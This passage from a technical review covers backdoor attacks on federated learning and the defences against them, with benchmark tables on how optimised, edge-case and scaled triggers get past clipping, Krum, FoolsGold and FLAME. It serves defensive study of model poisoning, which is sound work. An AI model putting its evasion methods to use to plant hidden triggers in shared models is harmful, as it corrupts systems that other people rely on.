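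Suppose one honest example in 100,000 contains the trigger. A model that fails on all such examples, and otherwise matches a clean model, loses 0.001 percentage points of accuracy on honest data. No ordinary test would reveal this loss. If a model is right 95% of the time, its measured accuracy on 10,000 test pictures has a standard error of about 0.22 percentage points, more than 200 times the loss from the backdoor. About nine in ten such test sets would contain no picture with the trigger. If the trigger is a pixel pattern that never occurs in honest data, the backdoor does not reduce accuracy on that data at all.

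*Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Neves, 2025) sorts backdoors by how their inputs relate to honest data. An in-distribution backdoor mislabels an ordinary class, for instance every dog as a truck. With ten equally large classes, this lowers accuracy by ten percentage points, which is hard to miss. Edge backdoors use inputs that are rare in honest data, and out-of-distribution backdoors use inputs from a class that honest data lack, such as camels in a driving system whose developers never thought of them. Because honest data contain few or no such inputs, these two kinds of backdoor lower accuracy very little or not at all.

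This shows only that the guarantee does not rule out the backdoor, not that an attacker can install it. Rarity also makes the backdoor easier to install, because honest clients correct the model only where training on their own data changes it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a backdoor triggered by a striped wall behind a car worked better than one triggered by green cars, and suggested that green cars were closer to honest clients' data. In their word predictor, 94% of the parameters were word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words. Clients update only the embeddings of words in their own data, so when a trigger sentence is rare, the parameters it depends on tend to keep the values the attacker gave them.

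### The dispute over whether backdoors work

Bagdasaryan and colleagues argued in 2018 that Byzantine-tolerant rules ensure "convergence (but not integrity)". They tested model replacement on images with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. Only the attacker had training pictures with the backdoor feature: 30 green cars, 21 cars with racing stripes or 12 cars in front of striped walls. The success rates of nearly 100% were measured on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three held-out pictures per backdoor, so they are weak evidence of how widely each backdoor generalised.

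The scaled-up update that model replacement relies on is conspicuous, which suggests an obvious defence. The paper anticipated it by adding a penalty to the attacker's training objective:

$$\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{ano}} .$$

The first term is the error on a mixture of ordinary and backdoored examples. The second measures how unusual the model would appear under the server's anomaly detector, which the attacker is assumed to know. Krum helped the attacker because it adopts a single update whole. Once it selects the malicious update, the attacker has replaced the global model without scaling anything.

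In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) disagreed about how serious the threat was. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with about 100 images each, and drew 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to read 7s written by 30 chosen people, about 300 images in all, as 1s. Unlike in the 2018 experiments, honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted inputs.

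Their main defence was norm clipping, which shortens any update longer than a limit $M$:

$$\Delta_k\;\mapsto\;\frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\|\Delta_k\|/M)} .$$

In the experiments, the attacker knew $M$, the limit on an update's length, and trained a backdoor to fit within it. Most honest updates had lengths below 2. With $M=3$ and 30 equally weighted clients, one attacker can move the average by at most 0.1 per round. This limit stopped the attack with almost no loss of main-task accuracy, even though an attacker took part in every round. A limit of 5 was too loose by itself but worked once the server also added a little random noise. Even without a defence, the attack was weaker when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious.

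These results did not hold for every task. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the approach, and in one setting clipping with noise cut the backdoor's success rate to 16%. But on three word-prediction backdoors built from Reddit comments, clipping alone left success rates of about 60% to 70%, and adding noise lowered them by only a few percentage points.

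In *Attack of the Tails* (2020), Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues replied to the Google team by choosing rarer inputs. They define an edge-case set as labelled examples whose inputs each have probability at most $p$ under the ordinary data distribution, for some small $p$ above zero. They exclude inputs of probability zero because they consider these easier to detect. Neves, by contrast, thinks out-of-distribution backdoors are probably the stealthiest, because developers do not consider such inputs.

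One of their backdoors made a CIFAR-10 classifier label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. CIFAR-10 has planes but none of Southwest's, so the attacker downloaded 245 photographs. Another made a sentiment classifier treat praise of the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. In the tests against defences, an attacker took part once every ten rounds and used one of three methods:

- ordinary training on a mixture of edge-case and normal examples;
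- training that repeatedly pulls the model back to within a fixed distance of the global model;
- the same restricted training followed by scaling, with the distance small enough for the scaled update to pass.

Attackers using either of the restricted methods got past norm clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum, a rule based on the geometric median, and weak noise after tuning the permitted distance to the defence. They did not try scaling against Krum, because Krum makes scaling unnecessary. Attackers who used ordinary training got past clipping and the geometric median but usually failed against Krum and Multi-Krum, because their updates differed too much from the others. Stronger noise could suppress the backdoor, but it also reduced accuracy, especially on correctly labelled Southwest planes.

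Both teams tried to make the model classify 7s as 1s, using the same digit dataset with 3,383 clients and 30 per round. Wang and colleagues took their 7s from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records, whose handwriting was absent from the honest clients' data. They report that their attack succeeded against clipping at 2, a tighter limit than the one that had been enough in Sun and colleagues' experiments. The two limits are not strictly comparable because the networks and starting points differed.

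The 300 target images in the earlier experiment were also rare, at fewer than one in 1,000. The honest clients' data probably protected them by including those same images, correctly labelled, and many similar 7s. A backdoor that barely lowers average accuracy is therefore not necessarily easy to install. Installing it is easier when honest data also do little to determine how the model behaves on the targeted inputs. When Wang and colleagues gave honest clients half of the edge-case examples with correct labels, the attack weakened but remained fairly strong.

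Later work has not settled how often attackers could meet the conditions for model replacement, the most dramatic version of the attack. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) rates it as potentially very effective but less realistic than slow poisoning over many rounds, because it requires a more powerful attacker and a model close to convergence.

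### What the hardness proof covers

Wang and colleagues also proved that detecting a backdoor is NP-hard in general, so unless P equals NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In their version of the problem, the defender has a neural network $f$ with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The defender also knows the correct function $g$, and must decide whether $f(x)=g(x)$ for every $x$ in the cube $[0,1]^d$.

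The proof translates a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, into this one. A 3-SAT problem consists of $m$ clauses, each requiring at least one of three true-or-false conditions to hold, and asks whether any assignment satisfies them all. The proof builds a network whose inputs stand for the variables. It computes a value $c_i(x)$ between 0 and 1 for each clause and outputs

$$f(x)=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_{i=1}^m c_i(x)-m+1\Big).$$

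With inputs of 0 and 1, the output is 1 if every clause holds and 0 otherwise. If $g$ is zero everywhere, any satisfying assignment is a "backdoor", so a general test for backdoors would solve 3-SAT.

The result therefore concerns exact equality on every possible input, for the worst network anyone could construct. It does not show that backdoors are hard to find in ordinarily trained networks. It also does not rule out a test that catches most backdoors, a test that looks for suspicious updates instead of examining the finished model, or a method that removes backdoors without detecting them. The definition of a backdoor is also very broad, covering any input on which $f$ and $g$ differ, so every classifier that makes an ordinary error has one.

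According to a further proposition, a backdoor can occupy a region so small that gradient-based searches are unlikely to find it. The proof contains an error. The inputs are uniform on the cube, and the region described as tiny contains every input whose coordinates average at least one half, which by symmetry is about half the cube. Raising the threshold to three quarters repairs the construction, since the region's probability is then at most $e^{-d/8}$. The repaired result shows that such a backdoor can exist, but not that attackers' backdoors are usually like this.

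Their other theorem links backdoors to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model errs. If a network has adversarial examples for the chosen inputs, then some limited change to one layer's weights creates a backdoor for the unaltered inputs without changing the network's outputs on the ordinary training examples. The proof needs a layer with at least as many units as there are examples, and it does not show whether the change would get past an aggregation rule.

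### The backdoors that robust rules do stop

Robust rules can still be very effective against backdoors. In *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025), two well-known backdoor attacks on a human-activity dataset succeeded about 90% of the time against plain averaging and 2% of the time against the trimmed mean. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues explain in *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) that robust aggregation works against backdoors whose updates lie far from the honest ones but lets through those whose updates lie close enough.

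Honest clients with unusual data suffer here too. Wang and colleagues gave one honest client 588 correctly labelled pictures of planes from another airline, WOW. Krum kept the attacker out, but it also rejected this client, and the model classified WOW's planes poorly.

Theory gives a further reason not to dismiss Byzantine robustness, even against the many backdoor attackers who only poison their data. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that, in one setting, these attackers are as powerful as those who send arbitrary updates. A malicious client can use converging fabricated gradients to steer the global model to a chosen target if and only if it can bring the model arbitrarily close to that target with a fabricated dataset. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) describes how the attacker builds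 this dataset, by generating random inputs and labelling them with the model it wants.

The theorem applies to personalised federated learning, where each client has its own model as well as the shared one. It assumes convex error functions and a learning method that recovers an honest client's preferred model if that client supplies enough data. Deep networks do not satisfy the convexity condition. Where the theorem applies, it shows that protection against Byzantine gradients also matters for data poisoning. It does not guarantee that the protection will succeed, and the target could be a backdoored model.

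A later result does not require convexity. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, consider error surfaces on which every point of zero slope is a lowest point. They prove that even if attackers can only poison data, no method of the usual gradient-based kind can guarantee an average error on honest data closer to the minimum than order

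$$\frac fn\cdot\frac{G^2}{\mu},$$

where $G^2$ again measures how much honest clients' gradients differ and $\mu$ measures how steeply the error rises away from its minimum. The trimmed mean with momentum achieves this order even against Byzantine clients. By this standard, a defender loses nothing by preparing for the more powerful attacker. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, found that the equivalence breaks down for generalisation, or performance on new data. The penalty there is of order $f/(n-f)$ for data poisoning but at least of order $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$ for Byzantine clients. With 10 malicious clients in 100 these are 0.11 and 0.35, constants aside.

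A rule with an optimal bound on average error can still let a backdoor through. Suppose a tenth of the clients are malicious and $G^2/\mu$ is only 0.01, so the unavoidable error is of order 0.001. The usual measure of error for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If a backdoored model gives the correct label a probability of 1 in 22,000 on each triggered input, its error on those inputs is about 10. If one honest example in 100,000 is triggered, this adds about 0.0001 to the average error, a tenth of the unavoidable error.

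Robust rules protect against backdoors that require updates that stand out, such as crude model replacement against the median or the trimmed mean. They also protect against backdoors on common inputs if the damage to average accuracy exceeds the error the guarantee allows. With very uneven data, the damage may not exceed that error. In the MNIST experiments by Allouah and colleagues, the best robust combination lost about 19 percentage points of accuracy under attack, nearly twice the loss from misreading every example of one digit. The guarantees do not cover a backdoor on rare or absent inputs when the attacker keeps each update close to the honest ones and can repeat the attack over many rounds. Neves reports that backdoors inserted gradually in this way got past ten defences.

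## Defences built for one attack, and how they fare against others

A defender can look for the traces that a particular attack leaves, instead of limiting everything a malicious client might send. For example, clients that plant the same backdoor may send similar updates, and an attacker with only one chance may send an update with a very large norm. A defence is attack-specific if it works only when such a trace is present. It relies mainly on an assumption about what attackers do, whereas Krum and the trimmed mean rely on assumptions about how many attackers there are and how much honest clients differ.

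Nguyen and colleagues found in their survey that existing defences were "mainly attack-driven". Researchers had shown that most of them worked against single-trigger backdoors or ordinary mislabelled inputs, and an attacker who knew the defence could get round it.

### FoolsGold: updates that are too similar

FoolsGold, which Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh proposed in 2018, is meant for an attacker who controls several clients. Those clients share a goal, so their updates should point in similar directions, while honest clients with non-IID data should differ more. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the server

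1. adds up each client's updates over past rounds, using only the most influential parameters of the model's output layer;
2. computes the cosine similarity between every pair of clients;
3. gives each client a weight $\alpha_k$ between 0 and 1, which is lower the more the client resembles another;
4. multiplies each client's current update by its weight before averaging.

In a simplified version of FoolsGold, a client's weight is one minus its highest similarity to any other client, and the server then rescales the weights to make the largest 1. Suppose two honest clients have accumulated updates of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two malicious clients both have (1, 1). The malicious clients have a similarity of 1 to each other, so their weights are 0. Each honest client has a similarity of 0.71 to the malicious ones, which would reduce its weight to 0.29 before rescaling. FoolsGold therefore has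 a "pardoning" step, which reduces a client's similarity to any other client whose own highest similarity is greater. Here it lowers 0.71 to 0.5, so both honest clients get a weight of 0.5, which rescaling raises to 1.

FoolsGold fails if honest clients are also alike. If every client has a similarity of 0.95 to some other client, each gets a weight of 0.05, rescaling raises every weight to 1, and the server does plain averaging again. Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020), in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, saw this happen when they divided Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, evenly among clients. The backdoor succeeded 100% of the time with FoolsGold, as it did with plain averaging.

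A lone attacker is another problem for FoolsGold, because the attacker has no second malicious client to resemble. Attackers can also train their clients to look normal. Nguyen and colleagues list FoolsGold as vulnerable to constrain-and-scale, the 2018 attack that does this by adding a penalty to the attacker's training objective for looking unusual.

### Norm clipping: updates that are too long

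Norm clipping, which Sun and colleagues used successfully in 2019, scales any update with a norm above a limit $M$ down to that limit. It suits defence against model replacement, because that attack relies on scaling up an update.

An attacker who can take part in many rounds does not need to send a large update in any of them. If each update's norm is limited to $M$ and one of ten equally weighted clients is malicious in each of 300 rounds, the attackers can move the model by up to $M/10$ per round and $30M$ in total, provided the honest clients do not undo the change.

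*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested clipping against two attacks that used the same kind of trigger, a fixed patch of pixels. In the first, malicious clients took part in a single round and scaled up their updates, and clipping cut the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.4% to 0%. In the second, they took part whenever the server happened to select them and did not scale their updates, and clipping only lowered the rate from 58.2% to 48.9%. On FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, clipping cut the scaled attack's success rate from 87.6% to 0.5%, but the repeated attack's rate rose slightly, from 65.2% to 66.9%.

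Tightening the limit on update length does not necessarily help. In the Fashion-MNIST experiments by Ozdayi and colleagues, honest updates had lengths of about 6, and the server clipped updates to a length of 4 and added noise. The attackers trained their updates to fit the limit, and the backdoor still succeeded every time.

### The robust learning rate: parameters on which clients disagree

Ozdayi and colleagues start from the idea that a backdoored model and a clean one must differ in some parameters. On those parameters, malicious clients will tend to push one way and honest clients the other way, or in no consistent direction. For each parameter $i$, the server adds up the signs of the clients' updates and compares the total with a threshold $\theta$:

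$$\eta_i=\begin{cases}\eta & \text{if }\left|\sum_k \operatorname{sgn}(\Delta_{k,i})\right|\ge\theta,\\ -\eta & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

It then averages the updates as usual and multiplies each parameter's average by $\eta_i$. If enough clients agree on a direction, the parameter moves that way, and otherwise it moves opposite to the average.

The CIFAR-10 experiment had 40 clients, 4 of them malicious, and $\theta=8$. If all four attackers try to raise a parameter on which the honest clients are split 18 to 18, the signs add up to 4. This is below $\theta$, so the server reverses the average. If 30 honest clients lower a parameter that matters for the main task, and the other six side with the attackers, the total is −20. Its magnitude exceeds $\theta$, so training proceeds normally. The attackers succeed if a small majority of honest clients happens to side with them. With 20 honest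 clients raising the parameter and 16 lowering it, the total is 8, which meets the threshold.

In that experiment the method lowered a backdoor's success rate from 88.6% to 9.0%, close to the 6.6% of an unattacked model, while main-task accuracy fell from 79.4% to 77.5%. On Fashion-MNIST it lowered the success rate from 100% to 0%, and accuracy fell by half a percentage point. The median, FoolsGold and clipping with noise all left the success rate at 100%.

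The method's weak point is disagreement among honest clients. If all 40 clients are honest but each one's sign for a parameter is effectively a coin toss, a server using $\theta=8$ reverses that parameter in about 73% of rounds. The convergence proof assumes that every parameter is reversed less than 25% of the time, and even then its bound contains a constant term that more training does not shrink. Ozdayi and colleagues found that the method slowed training in practice. They suggest switching it on only when the model has nearly converged, which in their experiments removed a backdoor that was already there.

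An attacker can exploit the assumption by choosing a trigger that needs less disagreement. The A3FL attack optimises a small patch against the current global model, and the IBA attack trains a separate neural network to produce the trigger. Dao and colleagues suggest that such triggers work well because they align with features the model already associates with the target class. Against the robust learning rate defence on CIFAR-10, a fixed patch averaged 11.3% success over the last 30 rounds of the attack, compared with 64.5% for A3FL and 60.8% for IBA.

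The success rates also swung widely around those averages. In each of the five repeated attacks on CIFAR-10, including the fixed patch, the rate reached 100% in at least one round. An operator who stopped training after such a round would release a model with a working backdoor.

### Trigger reconstruction: a small, fixed pattern

If a backdoor responds to a small patch, someone with access to the model and some ordinary pictures may be able to work out what the patch looks like. The usual method searches, for each class $t$, for a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$ that make the model output $t$ when the pattern covers the masked part of any picture:

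$$\min_{m,\,p}\;\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell\big(w;\,(1-m)\odot x_j+m\odot p,\;t\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1 .$$

Here $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and the last term penalises large masks. Covering most of a picture can make the model assign it to any class, so a class that needs only a tiny mask is suspicious. Training the model on correctly labelled pictures that carry the reconstructed pattern then weakens the link between trigger and output.

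In federated learning, the server normally has no images to run this search on. FLIP, a defence from 2023, has the clients run it instead. According to Dao and colleagues, the clients reconstruct triggers and then train on their own data with those triggers added.

The search can only find triggers that can be expressed as a mask and a pattern. Backdoors that respond to green cars or to an airline's livery have no common patch to recover. IBA generates its trigger with a network, and the trigger can vary from one image to the next. Dao and colleagues found that optimised triggers could succeed up to 60% of the time on CIFAR-10 before the attackers had poisoned anything. A clean model can therefore contain patterns that look like backdoors, which raises the risk of false alarms. FLPoison, BackFed and BackDFL, the three benchmarks discussed below, compare aggregation rules and detectors, so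 they offer little evidence on how well reconstruction works.

### A trigger in pieces

Xie, Huang and colleagues designed the distributed backdoor attack in 2019 to make malicious clients less conspicuous. The attacker cuts a trigger into pieces, such as the four arms of a plus sign, and gives each malicious client one piece to stamp on its training pictures. After training, the attacker uses the whole pattern. The clients learn from different pictures, so their updates should resemble one another less, and this makes the attack a natural test for FoolsGold. The attack is less of a problem for trigger reconstruction, because the pieces and the whole are both small and fixed.

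The attack was weaker than its designers' results had suggested. Dao and colleagues kept the total number of trigger pixels constant and used plain averaging at the server. They measured success rates of 37.8% on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on FEMNIST, compared with 58.2% and 65.2% for a patch that all the malicious clients shared. They attribute the attack's weaker performance to timing. In the original experiments, the server selected all the attackers together at regular intervals, whereas in theirs it selected clients at random. The attack became stronger again when they restored the original arrangement.

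Timing may be only part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues had every client take part in every round, and the distributed trigger still did worse than a shared one. Averaged over all the defences they tested, the distributed trigger succeeded 63.3% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 39.6% on MNIST, compared with 74.2% and 73.3% for the shared trigger.

FoolsGold did the opposite of what its assumption predicts. In Dao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, it lowered the success rate of the distributed trigger from 37.8% to 22.6% but raised that of the shared patch from 58.2% to 86.5%. Random client selection probably explains part of its failure against the shared patch. Ten of the 100 clients were malicious, and the server drew 10 clients per round, so only about 26% of rounds included two or more malicious clients. In the other rounds, FoolsGold had no malicious pair to detect.

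The robust learning rate did better. Ozdayi and colleagues split a plus-sign trigger among 4 of 40 clients and report that their method also worked well against this attack. In Dao and colleagues' tests, the distributed trigger succeeded 23.4% of the time despite this defence, about twice the rate for the shared patch.

### Explicit and hidden tuning

Some defences need information about the attack as a setting. Krum and the trimmed mean, for instance, need the number of malicious clients. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) calls a server that has such information an "informed" defender. This kind of tuning is at least easy to see. When Dao and colleagues used Multi-Krum as a detector, they gave it the exact number of malicious updates in each round. Even so, it caught 83% of the malicious updates in the fixed-patch attack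 on CIFAR-10 but only 26% on FEMNIST.

An "uninformed" defender needs no parameter for what attackers do. Yue and colleagues warn that this does not make a defence "attack-agnostic", because it can still depend on the attackers' behaviour. They argue that a defence based on the length of updates, or on distances between them, relies on attackers changing the size of what they send, and that one that filters out high-frequency components relies on the manipulation being in those components. They count Krum among the distance-based defences. Krum's guarantee does not rely on attackers changing the size of their updates, but the criticism is fair as far as detection goes.

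In their experiments, centred clipping, an uninformed defence that Karimireddy and colleagues combined with momentum, failed completely against an attack called ROP on all three tasks. ROP uses the same momentum to choose a direction at an angle to the one the server expects, so that the malicious update does not openly oppose the honest ones.

The choice of a defence's threshold can also depend on knowledge of the attack. Ozdayi and colleagues set $\theta$ to 4 when clients had similar data because that seemed to give the best trade-off between stopping the backdoor and preserving accuracy. With uneven data and three malicious clients expected per round, they chose 7 for the same reason. By their account, sensible values run from $f+1$ to $n-f$, so the range also depends on the attack. They repeated their tests with three other trigger patterns, which is some evidence that $\theta$ was not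 tuned too narrowly to one trigger. A real operator does not have the trigger and so could not choose $\theta$ this way.

Thresholds can also be tied to a dataset. Zhang and colleagues followed the original papers' settings as closely as they could, but FoolsGold failed to run on CIFAR-10. They attributed the failure to settings that do not adapt.

Errors in published code make the problem worse. Dao and colleagues found that most implementations of backdoor attacks added the trigger after normalising the image, although a real attacker has to add it before. The official code for A3FL allowed pixel values that no real image could have, and the attack became much weaker once Dao and colleagues corrected this. The code for another attack, 3DFed, contained a faulty version of a defence that the attack was supposed to beat. A threshold chosen to stop a faulty attack may therefore be wrong for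 the real one, and an attack reported to beat a defence may have succeeded only because the defence was implemented incorrectly.

### FLPoison: 15 attacks against 17 defences

Researchers usually test a defence against the kind of attack it was built for. To test defences against other attacks as well, Zhang and colleagues built FLPoison, a benchmark that runs every attack against every defence. It covers 2,040 settings, combining 15 attacks, 17 defences, two datasets, two training procedures, and two ways of splitting data across clients (similar or uneven). Eight of the attacks are untargeted, six are backdoors, and one flips labels to a chosen class.

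The table gives main-task accuracy under the untargeted attacks and attack success rate under the other seven, in per cent. Each figure is an average over attacks, training procedures and data splits.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: accuracy, untargeted | CIFAR-10: success, mostly backdoors | MNIST: accuracy, untargeted | MNIST: success, mostly backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 57.2 | 57.9 | 62.4 | 76.7 |
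| Krum | 60.2 | 9.0 | 58.4 | 29.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 64.6 | 8.6 | 57.2 | 32.5 |
| Bulyan | 63.0 | 11.3 | 56.4 | 27.8 |
| Median | 68.8 | 54.5 | 72.5 | 42.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.1 | 69.2 |
| FLTrust | 72.0 | 46.3 | 92.0 | 18.8 |
| DnC | 69.8 | 17.6 | 83.3 | 53.2 |
| Norm clipping | 65.4 | 54.5 | 77.9 | 75.6 |
| FoolsGold | failed to run | failed to run | 70.3 | 47.9 |
| FLAME | 67.4 | 17.9 | 76.6 | 22.2 |

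Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan were designed for untargeted attacks but were also effective against backdoors, cutting their success rate on CIFAR-10 by about 47 to 49 percentage points. Bulyan uses Krum to select updates and then averages the values nearest the median. The trimmed mean was not effective against backdoors, and the median was effective only on MNIST. DnC, which looks for the direction in which updates vary most and removes those furthest along it, cut the rate by 40 points on CIFAR-10 but by less than 24 on MNIST. Yue and colleagues also found DnC fairly robust against several untargeted attacks but vulnerable to two backdoor attacks, 3DFed and Neurotoxin. Neurotoxin changes only parameters that honest clients rarely update.

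The Krum family did better against backdoors than against the untargeted attacks it was designed for. Under untargeted attacks on MNIST, all three Krum rules gave lower accuracy than plain averaging. They can also reduce accuracy under backdoor attacks. With uneven CIFAR-10 data and one local training step per round, accuracy averaged 44.6% with Krum and 55.0% with plain averaging.

FLAME, a backdoor defence that combines clustering, clipping and noise, also raised accuracy under untargeted attacks, by 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 14 on MNIST. Norm clipping, which FLPoison also classes as a backdoor defence, raised it by 8 and 15 points, but lowered the success rate of backdoor attacks by only 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 1 on MNIST. FoolsGold raised accuracy under untargeted attacks by 8 points on MNIST.

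A low average attack success rate is limited evidence that a defence works. If one of seven attacks always succeeds and the other six never do, the average is 14%, which is lower than DnC's or FLAME's on CIFAR-10. Some of the attacks were also weak, which lowers the average. One that alternates between planting the backdoor and hiding it averaged 5.1% on CIFAR-10 across all the defences.

### BackFed: random selection and newer triggers

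BackFed, the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, focuses on backdoors under conditions meant to be more realistic. Attackers control 10% of clients but take part only when the server randomly selects them, and they do not share training data. The server has no clean dataset, which rules out FLTrust. Each defence first runs without an attack so that the model can adjust to it, and the repeated attacks then last 300 rounds.

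These are the CIFAR-10 success rates in per cent, averaged over the last 30 rounds of each attack. The edge-case attack uses rare inputs instead of an added pattern.

| Rule | Single round, scaled patch | Fixed patch | Distributed trigger | Edge-case | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.4 | 58.2 | 37.8 | 46.6 | 96.9 | 100 |
| Norm clipping | 0.0 | 48.9 | 9.5 | 46.8 | 90.0 | 100 |
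| FoolsGold | 100 | 86.5 | 22.6 | 14.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Robust learning rate | 0.0 | 11.3 | 23.4 | 2.8 | 64.5 | 60.8 |
| Krum | 75.8 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 32.5 | 31.9 | 100 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8 | 82.6 | 42.3 | 57.3 | 100 | 100 |

Krum kept out most fixed-patch updates in the repeated attack but let the scaled attack through, because the scaled updates were close to one another, though far from the honest ones. Norm clipping did nearly the opposite, stopping the scaled attack completely but doing little against the repeated one. The robust learning rate has the best overall record in the table and was the only rule that had any effect on IBA.

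Defences can lower accuracy even when there is no attack. Dao and colleagues trained a model from scratch on FEMNIST under each aggregation rule, with no attackers present. Plain averaging reached 74.8% accuracy, norm clipping 73.3%, Krum 68.2%, the median 54.1%, the robust learning rate 27.9% and FoolsGold 10.2%. Each FEMNIST client is an individual writer, so the clients' data differ naturally. FoolsGold did worst even though it was designed for differences of this kind.

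### BackDFL: no central server

*BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) tests 13 defences in decentralised federated learning, where there is no server and each client combines its own model with those of its neighbours in a network. The standard network has 20 clients with ten neighbours each, and 15% of the clients are malicious. The tests use CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign pictures, with data that is either similar or uneven across clients. A defence fails if the attack succeeds at least half the time on any honest client, which is a stricter test than an average across clients.

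IBA defeated the defences in 75% of these combinations, A3FL in 35% and Neurotoxin in 21%. On CIFAR-10, no defence kept IBA's success rate below 67%. Norm clipping kept Neurotoxin's success rate between 25% and 36%, but IBA succeeded against norm clipping at least 74% of the time on both datasets.

Differences between the clients' data could matter more than the choice of defence. On GTSRB, when clients had similar data, Multi-Krum kept the success rate of all three attacks at 6% or less. When the data was uneven, the same attacks succeeded between 77% and 85% of the time, because Multi-Krum assumes that honest updates lie close together and they no longer did.

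Bouchiha and colleagues also compared training with and without a server, using Neurotoxin on smartphone sensor data. With a server, Multi-Krum and two other defences held the attack's success rate to around 20% and left no lasting backdoor. Without one, they were less effective, and the attack's success rate against one of the three rose to nearly 100%. A client that sees only its neighbours has few updates to compare, and once its own model is contaminated, malicious updates start to look normal. One of the most consistent defences was the researchers' own, which adapts an existing method's threshold to the updates a client receives. Independent tests of this defence would be useful, because thresholds can easily end up fitted to the attacks being studied.

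### When a specific defence is the better choice

A defence that fails against most attacks may still be the right one if a single attack is much more likely than the others. If an app has millions of users and an attacker controls only a few phones, the server may select one of those phones once and never again, so the attacker has a strong incentive to scale up the update. In BackFed's tests, norm clipping eliminated this attack, while reducing accuracy on FEMNIST by 1.5 points and adding 0.05 seconds to a 0.35-second aggregation step. The median, a more general rule, reduced accuracy on FEMNIST by more than 20 points and still let the scaled attack succeed half the time on CIFAR-10.

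A specific defence can be worth having even against an adaptive attacker, if the attacker lacks the resources for the attacks that the defence leaves open. For example, an attacker who learns about clipping can switch to small, repeated updates, but this requires clients that the server selects again and again, which someone with a handful of phones does not have. The argument is much weaker for a group of ten hospitals that all take part in every round, because a malicious member can send an update every time.

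A defence built for one attack can still greatly reduce main-task accuracy. The robust learning rate lowered accuracy by half a point in Ozdayi and colleagues' test on evenly divided clothing pictures, but by 47 points in Dao and colleagues' test on handwriting divided by writer. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, though disagreement among honest clients about many parameters is an obvious possible cause. An operator can at least check for this loss in advance by measuring main-task accuracy.

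## Defences meant to hold across kinds of backdoor

An operator who does not know which attack is most likely needs a defence that works without that knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues wrote in their 2023 survey that a robust defence should ideally not rely on the type of backdoor attack. But they could name no applicable defence for three of the nine attack strategies they catalogued, including attacks that poison only part of the network.

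### Three meanings of "general"

A defence can work across different triggers, such as a patch of pixels, a phrase or the colour of a car. It can work across different ways of inserting the backdoor, from poisoned data fed in over many rounds to a single scaled-up update. It can also hold against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack to get around it. A defence may have any of these properties without the others.

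*Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGUS, a defence for training without a server. Each client tries to reconstruct a trigger from every model it receives, then checks whether other clients have found a similar one. This requires no prior knowledge of the trigger, and it cut attack success rates from over 70% to below 7%. But ARGUS is designed for small, compact patches, and it assumes that all the attackers share one trigger and one target class. A defence that does not need to know the trigger in advance may therefore still work only against certain kinds. *Color Matters* (2026) points out that researchers still test most defences on a narrow range of fixed triggers, so it is unclear whether their results carry over to triggers that mean the same thing but look different.

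The choice of trigger matters even for defences that inspect updates and never look for a trigger, because it affects how much a malicious client has to change the model, and so how easy its update is to spot. On CIFAR-10, the optimised triggers of the IBA attack got past every defence that Bouchiha and colleagues tested.

### FLAME: filter, clip, then add noise

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, a different group from the survey's, wanted a defence that made no specific assumptions about the attack or about how clients' data differ. They started from noise. Adding random noise to the global model can wipe out a backdoor without anyone knowing the trigger, but the amount needed usually damages the model too. FLAME therefore removes or shrinks the most harmful updates first, so that a little noise can deal with the rest. In each round the server

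1. measures the angle between every pair of submitted models, using cosine distance, which ignores length;
2. runs a clustering algorithm set to accept only a cluster containing more than half the clients, and rejects everyone outside it;
3. takes the median length of all $n$ updates, including the rejected ones, as a limit $S_t$;
4. shortens any accepted update that exceeds the limit;
5. averages the accepted updates and adds Gaussian noise to every parameter.

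If $A$ is the set of accepted clients, the new model is

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\frac1{|A|}\sum_{k\in A}\min\!\Big(1,\frac{S_t}{\|\Delta_k\|}\Big)\Delta_k+\mathcal N\big(0,\lambda^2S_t^2 I\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the amount of noise.

Scaling up an update does not change its direction, so a scaled update can pass the clustering step, but the server then shortens any update longer than the median length. If five updates have lengths 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 50, the limit is 2.1. This limit falls as honest updates shrink during training.

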